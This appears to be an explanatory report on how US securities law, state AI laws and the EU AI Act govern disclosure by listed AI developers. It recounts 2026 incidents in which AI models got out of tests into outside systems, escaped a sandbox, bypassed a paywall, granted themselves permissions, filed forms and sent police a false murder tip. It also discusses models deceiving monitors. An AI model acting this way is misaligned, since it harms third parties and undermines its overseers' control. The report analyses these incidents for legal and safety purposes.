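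A developer that wanted to be able to pause could sign shorter contracts or insist on the right to cancel. The SpaceXAI deal includes that right, at least from 2027. But paying for short-term computing pushed Anthropic into an operating loss in the third quarter, so this flexibility can be expensive.

### What no rule specifically requires

The disclosure rules deal mainly with amounts of money and when they are due. A developer can comply with them and still leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge how fast it is advancing or how careful it is being. Unless a particular fact is material and another statement would be misleading without it, the developer can keep these quantities to itself:

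- **Computing power per model.** Anthropic calls its computing "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides it. The accounts separate the cost of serving customers from research and development, which is how Tom's Hardware made its estimate, but they don't give the cost of training any one model.
- **Training plans.** A developer needn't announce when its next large training run will begin, how big it will be or what abilities it expects the model to have.
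- **Chips and electricity.** Anthropic names four families of chips but gives neither the share of each nor its total capacity in gigawatts. Dollar figures are a poor substitute, because prices per unit of computing differ between contracts and change over time.
- **Spending on safety.** Companies must disclose their total research and development expense but needn't separate safety from the rest, and Anthropic's draft did not.

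Outsiders can make only a crude estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety. Anthropic said that 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in one week of July. If the same share applied to the whole $5.9 billion of computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, safety computing would have cost about $360 million. But that $5.9 billion includes work other than AI research, one week may not be typical, and the estimate leaves out the salaries of safety staff.

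## Must a listed developer report an AI safety incident, and how soon?

The rules on computing contracts specify what a company must disclose and, for the most part, when, but no SEC form has an item for AI safety incidents. These are events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, either because someone misuses it or because it acts without authorisation. A listed developer has to work out whether such an event fits a rule that the SEC or an exchange wrote for something else. The closest rule with a fixed deadline is for cybersecurity and mainly covers attacks on the company, not attacks by its models.

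### The four-day rule for cybersecurity incidents

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC adopted in 2023, requires a listed company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business. The company must decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it, but the four days start only once it has decided, so a company that needs three weeks to investigate can lawfully report in the fourth week. It can file later if the US attorney general determines that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

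The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" the information systems of a company that files with the SEC. The occurrence must put at risk the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. The systems include those the company uses but doesn't own, such as rented servers.

Suppose a listed developer's model gets out of a test and enters a hospital's network through systems the developer uses. The intrusion can count as unauthorised even though nobody intended it, because the SEC said when it adopted the rule that accidents can qualify. But the systems at risk belong to the hospital. Read literally, Item 1.05 requires the developer to report the intrusion only if the model also endangered the developer's own systems or data. If a listed company owns the hospital, that company must report the intrusion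 if it is material to the company's own investors.

A lawyer could argue for a broader reading, because a model that defeats the barriers around a test has overridden a security control on a system its developer uses, which could put that system's integrity at risk. The argument is weaker if someone left the test connected to the internet, as happened in Anthropic's tests.

The definition fits better when a model misbehaves on the developer's own systems. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes AI models, including its own, getting around network restrictions and giving themselves permissions they should not have had. If this happened on the developer's systems, it could well be a cybersecurity incident, though a single episode would rarely be material. If hackers stole a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which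 are enough to let someone else run the model), the theft would clearly fit the definition and could easily be material.

The SEC may rescind Item 1.05. In April 2026, SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, and other business groups urged it to do so, arguing that voluntary and periodic reports are enough (SIFMA, 2026). LexBlog notes that two Republican-appointed commissioners opposed the rule in 2023 and that Republican appointees have since become the majority. Companies were still reporting under Item 1.05 in the summer of 2026. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide, says that River Financial reported an incident under it on 25 June and amended the report three times over the next five weeks. If the SEC rescinded the item, cyberattacks on developers would fall under the looser rules that already govern most AI incidents.

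### Voluntary reports

A company can use Item 8.01 of Form 8-K to report any event it considers important to shareholders. Companies often use it for cyberattacks. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that reported incidents on Form 8-K between April 2024 and early 2025. Of these, 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05.

The SEC's staff had encouraged companies to keep voluntary reports separate from Item 1.05 filings. In 14 comment letters sent in mid-2024, the staff questioned, among other things, the use of Item 1.05 for incidents that companies had not found material (Debevoise & Plimpton, 2025). A company can start with a voluntary report, but if it later finds the incident material, it must file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that finding (Loeb & Loeb).

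An AI developer could use Item 8.01 in the same way to report a break-in by its model, though filing would be optional. The report would go into the SEC's public database with a recorded filing time, and the developer could not quietly edit it afterwards, as it could a post on its own website.

Item 7.01 is also voluntary in most cases, but companies use it to comply with Regulation FD, the SEC's rule against selective disclosure. If an executive deliberately tells an analyst or a large shareholder material news, the company must tell the public at the same time. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must generally do so within 24 hours. The rule covers only disclosures to market professionals and to shareholders who might trade, so a listed developer can brief the White House on an incident without publishing anything.

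Companies can also comply with Regulation FD without an 8-K. In 2012 the chief executive of Netflix announced a viewing record on his personal Facebook page. The SEC investigated and concluded in 2013 that a company may announce material news on social media or its website if it has told investors where to look. This matters for AI developers because their executives often announce important decisions in essays and posts.

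### Exchange rules, periodic reports and insider trading

Nasdaq requires listed companies to promptly disclose any material information that is likely to affect the value of their shares or influence investors' decisions. During trading hours, they must notify the exchange at least ten minutes before an announcement so it can halt trading if necessary. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also expects companies to release market-moving news quickly. The large US developers that have listed are all on Nasdaq, so the NYSE rule would matter mainly if OpenAI listed there.

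The Nasdaq rule is broader than Item 1.05 because it covers material news of any kind, including a model's attack on someone other than the developer. But it requires disclosure "promptly" without setting a deadline in days, and a company may wait if it can keep the news confidential and immediate disclosure would harm its business. Confidentiality is hard to maintain once rumours begin, and Nasdaq can then expect a clear public statement. The exchange can reprimand or delist a company that breaks the rule, though delisting would also hurt the shareholders the rule protects.

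An incident that none of these rules covers may still have to appear in the next periodic report. A 10-Q must update the risk factors if they have changed materially, and the notes to the accounts must describe lawsuits that could lead to a material loss. TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such incidents could bring lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and damage to its reputation even if no one is harmed, so even a near miss could affect the accounts.

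If the SEC adopts its proposal for half-yearly reporting, a company that files a report in August could wait until about March to file the next one. An incident in late August might then stay out of periodic reports for more than six months.

The ban on insider trading sets no deadline for disclosure, but it gives executives who want to sell shares, and companies that want to buy back or issue shares, a reason to disclose an incident. After hackers stole data from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, one of its executives worked out that there had been a breach, sold nearly $1 million of shares before the company announced it, and went to prison for insider trading.

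Directors and senior executives must also report their own trades within two business days. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* mentions one such filing, for a director's purchase at the $83 offer price on 20 November. Securities law sets no fixed deadline for telling investors about a model's break-in at another company.

### How developers disclosed the incidents of 2026

The table lists the incidents in order of disclosure. Most of the dates come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. The dates for the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it. The dates for OpenAI's September sandbox escape come from the Press Trust of India. "None reported" means press coverage of the incident mentions no securities filing.

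| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When and how it disclosed it | Securities filing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, own announcement | None due; OpenAI is private |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Late July | 30 July, website post | Prospectus, 26 October |
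| Meta's Muse model enters another company's systems | No date given | No date given | 5 August, company statement | None reported |
| Anthropic finds a fourth case | No date given | No date given | September, own announcement | Prospectus, 26 October |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | No date given | 18 September, after a press inquiry | None reported |
| An OpenAI agent gets out of its sandbox | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September, own report | None due; OpenAI is private |
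| Anthropic's models submit forms to government websites | No date given | No date given | About 10 October, website report | None reported |
| Claude bypasses a paywall on Georgia voter counts | No date given | No date given | 25 October, own announcement | None reported |

Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI later disclosed its part in the attack, one day after tracing it to its agents. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's late-September announcements to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

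OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to check its own records. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The earliest incident was in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the tests connected to the internet. Meta also attributed its incident to a misconfiguration in Irregular's tests.

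CyberScoop reports that Anthropic began its review the week before the announcement and contacted the affected organisations the week of the announcement. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusions. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that one of the three had not yet heard from Anthropic when the company published.

Suppose Anthropic had been listed and had found these incidents material on Monday 27 July. Even if Item 1.05 had applied, Anthropic's report would have been due on Friday 31 July, a day after it published, so the rule would not have made it disclose sooner. The longer delay was between April and July, when Anthropic apparently didn't know what its models had done. Item 1.05 does not require a company to search its records for incidents.

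Listed companies must maintain procedures that get important information to the executives who decide what to disclose. In 2021 the SEC fined First American, an insurer, nearly $500,000 because its executives had made public statements about a security flaw without knowing that their staff had found it months earlier. A listed AI developer could have the same problem if a testing team noticed an incident and the legal department never heard about it.

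Google, which is part of the listed company Alphabet, confirmed the break-ins at least three and a half months after they happened, and only when the Wall Street Journal asked. Alphabet had to file a quarterly report by 10 August, before the news was public, but it isn't known when Google found out. Even if it knew by then, intrusions into three companies without large losses would be hard to call material for a group of Alphabet's size. The delay therefore doesn't show that Alphabet broke any securities rule, though it does show that a listed company can keep such an event quiet for months. Two private companies disclosed their incidents within days of finding them.

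Anthropic's website posts also included information that Item 1.05 doesn't require. In the original post, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. According to CyberScoop's account of the disclosure, one model carried on after recognising that its target was real, another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and a third stopped.

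In a follow-up, Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulated version of one incident. The models took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at what Anthropic called "concerning rates". Because they took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world. A safety researcher would learn more from this than from the estimate of financial impact that Form 8-K calls for.

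But Anthropic also described the incidents in its prospectus, which carries strict legal liability. Hindustan Times reports that in one case, the model changed settings on an outside system and accessed a person's private data. Anthropic also told investors that it had found no evidence of models coordinating with each other or deliberately trying to escape human oversight. If that statement were false, investors could sue over it much more easily than if it had appeared in a blog post.

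### What Anthropic has disclosed since listing

Press coverage up to early December mentions no Form 8-K from Anthropic about an AI safety incident. The company has probably filed routine 8-Ks, because a new charter usually takes effect when a company lists, and the company must report it. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* calls a training delay the company's first significant announcement as a listed company.

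On 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January, and for longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress. He said no specific incident had caused the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also moved dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards.

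Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 that day, or 15.9%. This added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, assuming about 18 billion shares, the number implied by its $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price. Some of the rise may have had other causes, since MarketBeat also mentions a wider recovery in AI shares and Anthropic's expected inclusion in a stock index. But investors would very probably consider a delay to the next model important.

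No item on Form 8-K specifically covers a training delay. Nasdaq's disclosure rule applies if the news is material, and a public essay can satisfy it if investors know to look there. The date of Anthropic's decision also matters, because a prospectus must be accurate and complete when the company sells shares, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November. The press coverage doesn't say when Anthropic made the decision. Diario Popular reports that the prospectus had warned that Anthropic might stop parts of its development again if its security was inadequate.

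### What AI-specific laws add

AI-specific laws set deadlines for reporting to governments, and they apply whether or not the developer is listed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

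- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
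- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but shortens the standard reporting deadline to 72 hours. Large developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

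The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that run from when the provider learns its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused. The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these providers since August 2026.

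The next table applies these rules to five events for a developer that is listed in the United States and also offers its models in Europe.

| Event | SEC Item 1.05 | California and New York | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackers steal a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | Yes, if material | Probably not | Yes, if the breach is serious; within five days |
| A model under test enters another company's systems | Probably not | Probably not, without death, injury or catastrophic harm | Probably, if the breach is serious |
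| A model deceives its developer's monitoring during ordinary work | Perhaps, but rarely material | Yes, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably not, unless serious harm follows |
| A chatbot contributes to one user's death | No | Probably not | Yes, within ten days |
| A developer blocks users who seek help with a biological weapon | No | No, unless harm follows | No, unless harm follows |

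California's law would require a report on a deceptive model before anyone was hurt, which neither the SEC's rule nor the EU's clearly does. The EU's rules cover a single death, and also the theft of model weights, even if no one is injured. The SEC's rule, Item 1.05, could cover a cyberattack that shut down a developer's service for a week and cost it billions in sales, even if no model behaved strangely.

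None of these rules clearly covers the last event in the table, which Anthropic disclosed voluntarily in September. According to TRT Haber, the company said it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons.

The EU column is less certain for the 2026 break-ins. Some of the victims may have been outside Europe and some of the models were unreleased, so the AI Office and the developers could disagree about whether the duty applied. Google might also have reported the Gemini break-ins to the AI Office in May or June without the public knowing, because these reports are generally confidential.

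California's reports are confidential too. The state exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. So investors can't rely on AI-specific laws to learn about incidents, but the reports could help them later if they sue. Suppose a developer told California in March that its model had deceived its monitors, then told shareholders in May only that models "could" do so. The report would be strong evidence of what the company already knew, if the shareholders could obtain it in court.

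Victims need notice sooner than investors or regulators do, since they can't close a security hole they don't know about. State data-breach laws generally require the organisation that holds personal data to notify the people affected, but an organisation that never notices the intrusion depends on the developer to tell it.

The White House took up this problem in October, after Anthropic reported further unauthorised actions. In a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and other agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which did not process them. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the White House and told each agency involved. Officials then said that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. They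 apparently set no deadline, and their statement is easier to withdraw than a statute.

All these duties depend on the developer knowing that its own model was responsible, and none of the reporting deadlines starts until it does. In September the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to break into a Canadian government website. KTVU quotes Transluce as saying the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but that it could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

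## Who can sue or punish a developer for misleading disclosure?

Investors can sue a developer that misled them, the SEC can bring a civil case, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Anthropic's shareholders have the strongest case if the error is in its registration statement, because they don't have to prove that anyone at the company knew about it. They usually do have to prove this if the error is in an essay or a later quarterly report.

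| | Section 11 of the 1933 Act | Rule 10b-5 | SEC enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statements covered | The registration statement | Any statement connected with buying or selling securities, including a private company's | Both, plus failures to file what the rules require |
| Who can bring the case | Buyers who can trace their shares to the registration statement | Buyers and sellers who relied on the statement | The SEC |
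| State of mind | Irrelevant for the company | Intent or recklessness | Negligence is enough for some charges |
| Reliance | Generally not needed | Needed, but courts often presume it | Not needed |
| Loss | The company must prove that something else caused it | The investor must prove that the misstatement caused it | Not needed |
| Time limit | One year from discovery, and three years from the offering | Two years from discovery, and five from the violation | Generally five years for penalties |

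Prosecutors must prove a wilful violation beyond reasonable doubt, and an executive convicted under the 1934 Act faces up to 20 years in prison. States can also bring cases. New York's attorney general, for example, can sue for securities fraud under the state's Martin Act without proving intent.

### Section 11 and the price of a faulty prospectus

A company is liable under Section 11 if its registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that it needed to include, even if the mistake was honest. Its directors, the executives who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. Auditors have a similar defence for the accounts they certified.

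If anyone sues over Anthropic's offering, how well the banks checked the prospectus could be an issue. Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reports that people close to the process complained of a compressed timetable and rushed approval of documents. Anthropic also told some of its 22 underwriters to put no more than four bankers on the deal, though the banks found a way around this. A shareholder's lawyer would certainly ask how a bank told to use only four people checked a 335-page prospectus, but none of this shows that the prospectus is wrong.

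Under the statute, an investor who still holds the shares can claim the price paid minus the shares' value on the day of the suit, which is normally the market price. An investor who has sold can claim the price paid minus the sale price. In both cases, any amount paid above the offer price doesn't count.

Suppose investors discover a serious misstatement in Anthropic's prospectus and sue when the shares are at $60:

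- loss per share: $83 − $60 = $23
- loss on the 980 million shares in the offering: 980 million × $23 = about $22.5 billion

The banks' 147 million extra shares would add $3.4 billion. Someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened has lost $51.50 a share but can claim only $23. The chipmakers and technology companies that bought $26 billion of shares privately can't use Section 11, because Anthropic didn't register that sale.

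Anthropic could reduce the $22.5 billion by proving that part of the fall had other causes. If AI shares in general had dropped 20%, Anthropic's would have gone from $83 to $66.40 anyway, leaving a loss of $6.40 a share, or $6.3 billion, to attribute to the disclosure. Economists for each side would dispute how much each cause contributed. The argument would be a natural one for Anthropic because its shares lost 8.5% on their second day of trading, as investors sold AI companies generally.

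Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed this for a company whose registered and unregistered shares had begun trading on the same day. Tracing is easy just after a conventional offering, when insiders are still under a lock-up, a temporary agreement not to sell. Once insiders can sell, their unregistered shares mix with the others, and brokers hold them all in a common pool. Someone who buys on the market after that usually can't prove where the shares came from. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, as Legal 500 notes, so tracing will get harder with each release. If investors could trace only half the shares in the example, the $6.3 billion would fall to about $3.1 billion.

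Most such cases end in a settlement far below the statutory maximum. Facebook raised $16 billion in its 2012 offering, and its shares lost more than half their value within four months. Investors claimed it had hidden a weakening revenue outlook, and the company settled for $35 million.

Few of Anthropic's investors now have a Section 11 loss, because the shares have recovered from their early dip. cash.ch's *Anthropic auf Rekordhoch* reports a low of just under $74. Someone who bought at $83 and sold at the low lost about $9 a share, but would have a claim only if the registration statement was misleading. Press coverage up to early December mentions no securities suit against the company.

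### Rule 10b-5 and the need to prove intent

Rule 10b-5 covers everything a company tells investors, including speeches and blog posts. An investor who sues under the rule must prove a false or misleading statement of material fact, an intent to deceive or a reckless disregard for the truth, reliance on the statement, and a loss that the statement caused. In the Ninth Circuit, where most of the large developers are based, recklessness must be close to deliberate.

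Intent is the hardest thing for outsiders to show. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors must state facts that support a strong inference of intent before they can demand the company's internal documents. In *Tellabs* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Suppose a developer announces that its monitoring works, while a testing team's report contains evidence that it doesn't. Investors have a good case if the executives had read the report, but may have none if it never left the team. They probably can't find out which happened without a leak or a former employee willing to talk.

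Reliance is easier to prove because *Basic*, the merger case that set the test for uncertain events, also allowed courts to presume that investors rely on a market price that reflects public statements. Without that presumption, each investor would have to prove they had read the statement, and class actions would rarely be possible. The company can defeat the presumption by showing that the statement didn't affect the price.

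Proving loss can be a serious obstacle in safety cases. Investors normally do it by showing that the share price fell when the truth came out. But Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced a training delay over safety. If the price doesn't fall when an incident is revealed, or rises because investors welcome the developer's response, they have no loss to recover, however dangerous the incident was.

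### Forecasts and general claims about safety

The 1995 statute also created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and management's plans. A company is protected from private suits over such a statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful, specific warnings. It is also protected if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

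The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings, probably because a company going public has a strong incentive to exaggerate and no record of public forecasts for buyers to check. It doesn't cover financial statements either. Now that Anthropic is listed, it can use the safe harbour for statements about new plans, such as Amodei's plan to start training the next model in January, if they meet the conditions. The safe harbour never prevents the SEC from taking enforcement action.

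Vague statements such as "safety is our priority" would rarely support a suit, because courts treat them as puffery, meaning talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. In the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company whose products Russian hackers had compromised, a judge in 2024 dismissed the claims over general assurances about security in the company's blog posts, podcasts and press releases. He let the SEC proceed over a statement on the company's website that described particular password and access controls. For an AI developer, "we take misuse seriously" would probably be puffery, but "we test every model for biological misuse before release" is specific enough to check.

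Calling a claim an opinion gives only partial protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for that opinion. A developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" without having tested them, or after its own engineers disagreed, could be liable under Section 11.

The closest precedent for a safety failure is Boeing's 2022 settlement with the SEC. The company paid $200 million to resolve charges over statements it made after a 737 MAX crashed in 2018. It had assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had found a continuing problem with its flight-control software. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC based the case on negligence, so it didn't have to prove that Boeing meant to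 deceive anyone.

### Cases about AI so far

Most government cases have been about "AI washing", in which companies claim to have AI they don't have or exaggerate how well it works. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice systems for drive-through restaurants, without imposing a penalty. Presto had claimed that its product eliminated human order-taking, when most orders still needed human help.

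Founders of private companies can also face charges. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million from investors. The prosecutors alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. A year earlier, both agencies had charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment company, over false claims about its customers and technology.

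Investors have also sued. In 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed Section 11 claims to proceed against GigaCloud, an online marketplace, over its offering documents' statements about using AI in logistics. The ruling did not decide whether those statements were misleading, but it shows that Section 11's strict standard applies to descriptions of AI in an IPO.

Three later suits concern much larger companies:

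- **Apple.** Shareholders sued in June 2025, alleging that Apple had misled them about how soon it could deliver an AI-enhanced version of its assistant Siri.
- **CoreWeave.** Shareholders sued in January 2026, alleging that the cloud provider had overstated its ability to meet demand and concealed delays at a data centre.
- **Oracle.** Bondholders sued the same month under Section 11, which also covers registered bonds. They alleged that when Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, it did not disclose that it would soon need to borrow much more for AI data centres.

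These are allegations, and none of the three cases is known to have gone to trial. The Oracle claim is the most relevant to frontier developers because, under its theory, a company can be liable for concealing the cost of computing.

No court appears to have decided a securities case about an AI safety incident. The 2026 break-ins haven't produced an obvious case either, because OpenAI was private, Anthropic described its incidents before it sold shares to the public, and Alphabet and Meta are so large that investors would struggle to prove a material loss.

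### Mandatory arbitration

Shareholders usually sue as a class, because few have lost enough to justify the cost of suing alone. A company can prevent class actions if its bylaws require each shareholder to go to a private arbitrator. The SEC used to effectively stop companies with such bylaws from going public by refusing to let their registration statements take effect early. It dropped this policy in September 2025 by a vote of three to one, according to Simpson Thacher's *Seeking to Bolster IPOs, SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Mandatory Arbitration* (2025).

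The SEC gave its reasons in *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers With Certain Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025). Both securities statutes forbid investors to waive compliance with them, but the SEC found nothing in them that clearly overrides the Federal Arbitration Act, which tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements. It added that individual arbitration isn't unlawful merely because it leaves some people too little incentive to bring a claim.

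SpaceX used the new policy nine months later. According to Fortune (2026), the pension funds that objected knew of no major US company that had done this in a public offering. SpaceX's bylaws send most shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, a state court. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* explains that if this court rules that it lacks jurisdiction, the dispute goes to arbitration in Houston. Section 11 claims stay in the Business Court because state courts can hear them, but Rule 10b-5 claims end up in arbitration because only federal courts can hear them. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that SpaceX planned this result, and that the design makes an arbitration clause look like an ordinary choice of court.

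Companies commonly choose which court will hear investors' claims. After the Supreme Court confirmed in *Cyan* (2018) that investors can bring 1933 Act claims in state courts, many companies adopted clauses requiring investors to bring them in federal court. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025) notes that state judges often have busier schedules and less experience with these claims. Delaware's highest court upheld such clauses in *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), as The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026) recounts.

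SpaceX goes much further by banning class actions in court and arbitration, while reserving its own right to combine shareholders' claims. Shareholders also give up jury trials, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New Shareholder Arbitration Policy* (2026). People who later buy the shares on the market are probably bound by these terms too, because the law generally treats buying a share as agreeing to the bylaws.

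Suppose SpaceX's shares were at $100 when investors discovered a misstatement in its prospectus. An investor who bought 100 shares at the offer price of $135 could claim at most $3,500, which would not pay for a securities lawyer. A fund with 5 million shares could claim $175 million and would have good reason to bring its own claim. The ban would therefore mostly shut out small investors. It could also backfire on SpaceX. *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) reports lawyers' warnings that the company might face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

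The ban is most open to challenge in the Texas court, because the Arbitration Act supports a class-action ban in an arbitration agreement but not one that applies to a lawsuit. Investors could argue in that court that the ban illegally waives their rights under the 1933 Act. SpaceX's shares fell below the offer price in mid-July, so some buyers have losses to claim for. As of 1 October, no court had significantly tested the bylaws.

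Anthropic doesn't appear to have adopted an arbitration clause, as SpaceX did. Press coverage of its offering mentions none, and a clause would be legally risky because Anthropic is a Delaware company. Under a Delaware statute in force since August 2025, bylaws can restrict where shareholders bring claims like these only if shareholders can still sue in at least one Delaware court. The SEC took no position on whether the Arbitration Act overrides that statute. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, told Consumer Finance Monitor that the Act may not override it. He argues that the state is itself a party to a company's charter, so without Delaware's consent there is no arbitration agreement to enforce.

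Arbitration clauses don't bind the SEC, but SEC enforcement doesn't fully replace private suits. Class-action settlements returned $3.7 billion to investors in 2024, compared with $345 million through SEC enforcement, according to Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*. Labaton represents investors in such suits, so it has an interest in the comparison. The SEC won orders for $8.2 billion in penalties and repayments that financial year, more than half of it in one cryptocurrency case. Arbitration also usually takes place in private, so outsiders may not see the internal emails and test results that a lawsuit can bring into the public record.

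### The SEC's priorities and whistleblowers

Under Paul Atkins, the SEC has concentrated on fraud that takes money from investors and has brought fewer cases against listed companies. Cornerstone Research and New York University counted about 30% fewer such cases in fiscal 2025 than in the year before. The SEC dropped the rest of its SolarWinds case in November 2025. But the unit it created in February 2025 for cyber and emerging technologies lists fraud involving AI among its priorities. The SEC is therefore more likely to pursue a founder who claims to have an AI product that doesn't exist than a developer whose safety policy overstates its testing. A later SEC could be stricter, and it can usually seek penalties for conduct up to five years old.

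Employees are the most likely to know that a safety claim is false. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects if their original information leads to a case with sanctions above $1 million. On a penalty the size of Boeing's, that would be $20 million to $60 million. But the information has to concern a violation of securities law, so an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous can't get an award unless the company has also misled investors about the danger.

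Protection from retaliation depends partly on whether the company is listed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies even if they report suspected fraud only to a manager. Someone at a private developer generally has to report to the SEC to be protected, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that the other main federal protection covers only people who have done so. California's SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks from AI, even if no investor has been misled.

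SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone, including private companies, from impeding people from contacting the SEC about a possible violation. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers accused OpenAI of breaking the same rule. In a letter to the SEC's chair, they alleged that its agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected that the agreements banned criticism of the company with no exception for reports to the SEC, and they asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from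 its exit paperwork. The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint.

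## Does disclosure change how companies act and what they say about safety?

Disclosure can change a company's behaviour even if nobody sues or votes. If a disclosure shows investors that a company is riskier than they thought, some sell or demand a higher return, and raising money becomes more expensive for the company. Managers who own shares, or who expect to sell more of them, then have a reason to reduce the risk. Reputation can have a similar effect, because customers, recruits and journalists also read the news, and it may embarrass executives.

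Any of these steps can fail. Investors may already know about the risk or not care about it, and managers may hide the problem instead of fixing it. Researchers have tested whether disclosure changes behavior at mines, factories and hacked companies, but not yet at AI developers.

### Mine safety records in SEC filings

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded partly through securities law. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, companies that file with the SEC and operate US mines must list their serious safety citations in annual and quarterly reports. They must also file an 8-K within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger. These duties apply even if the information is not material to investors.

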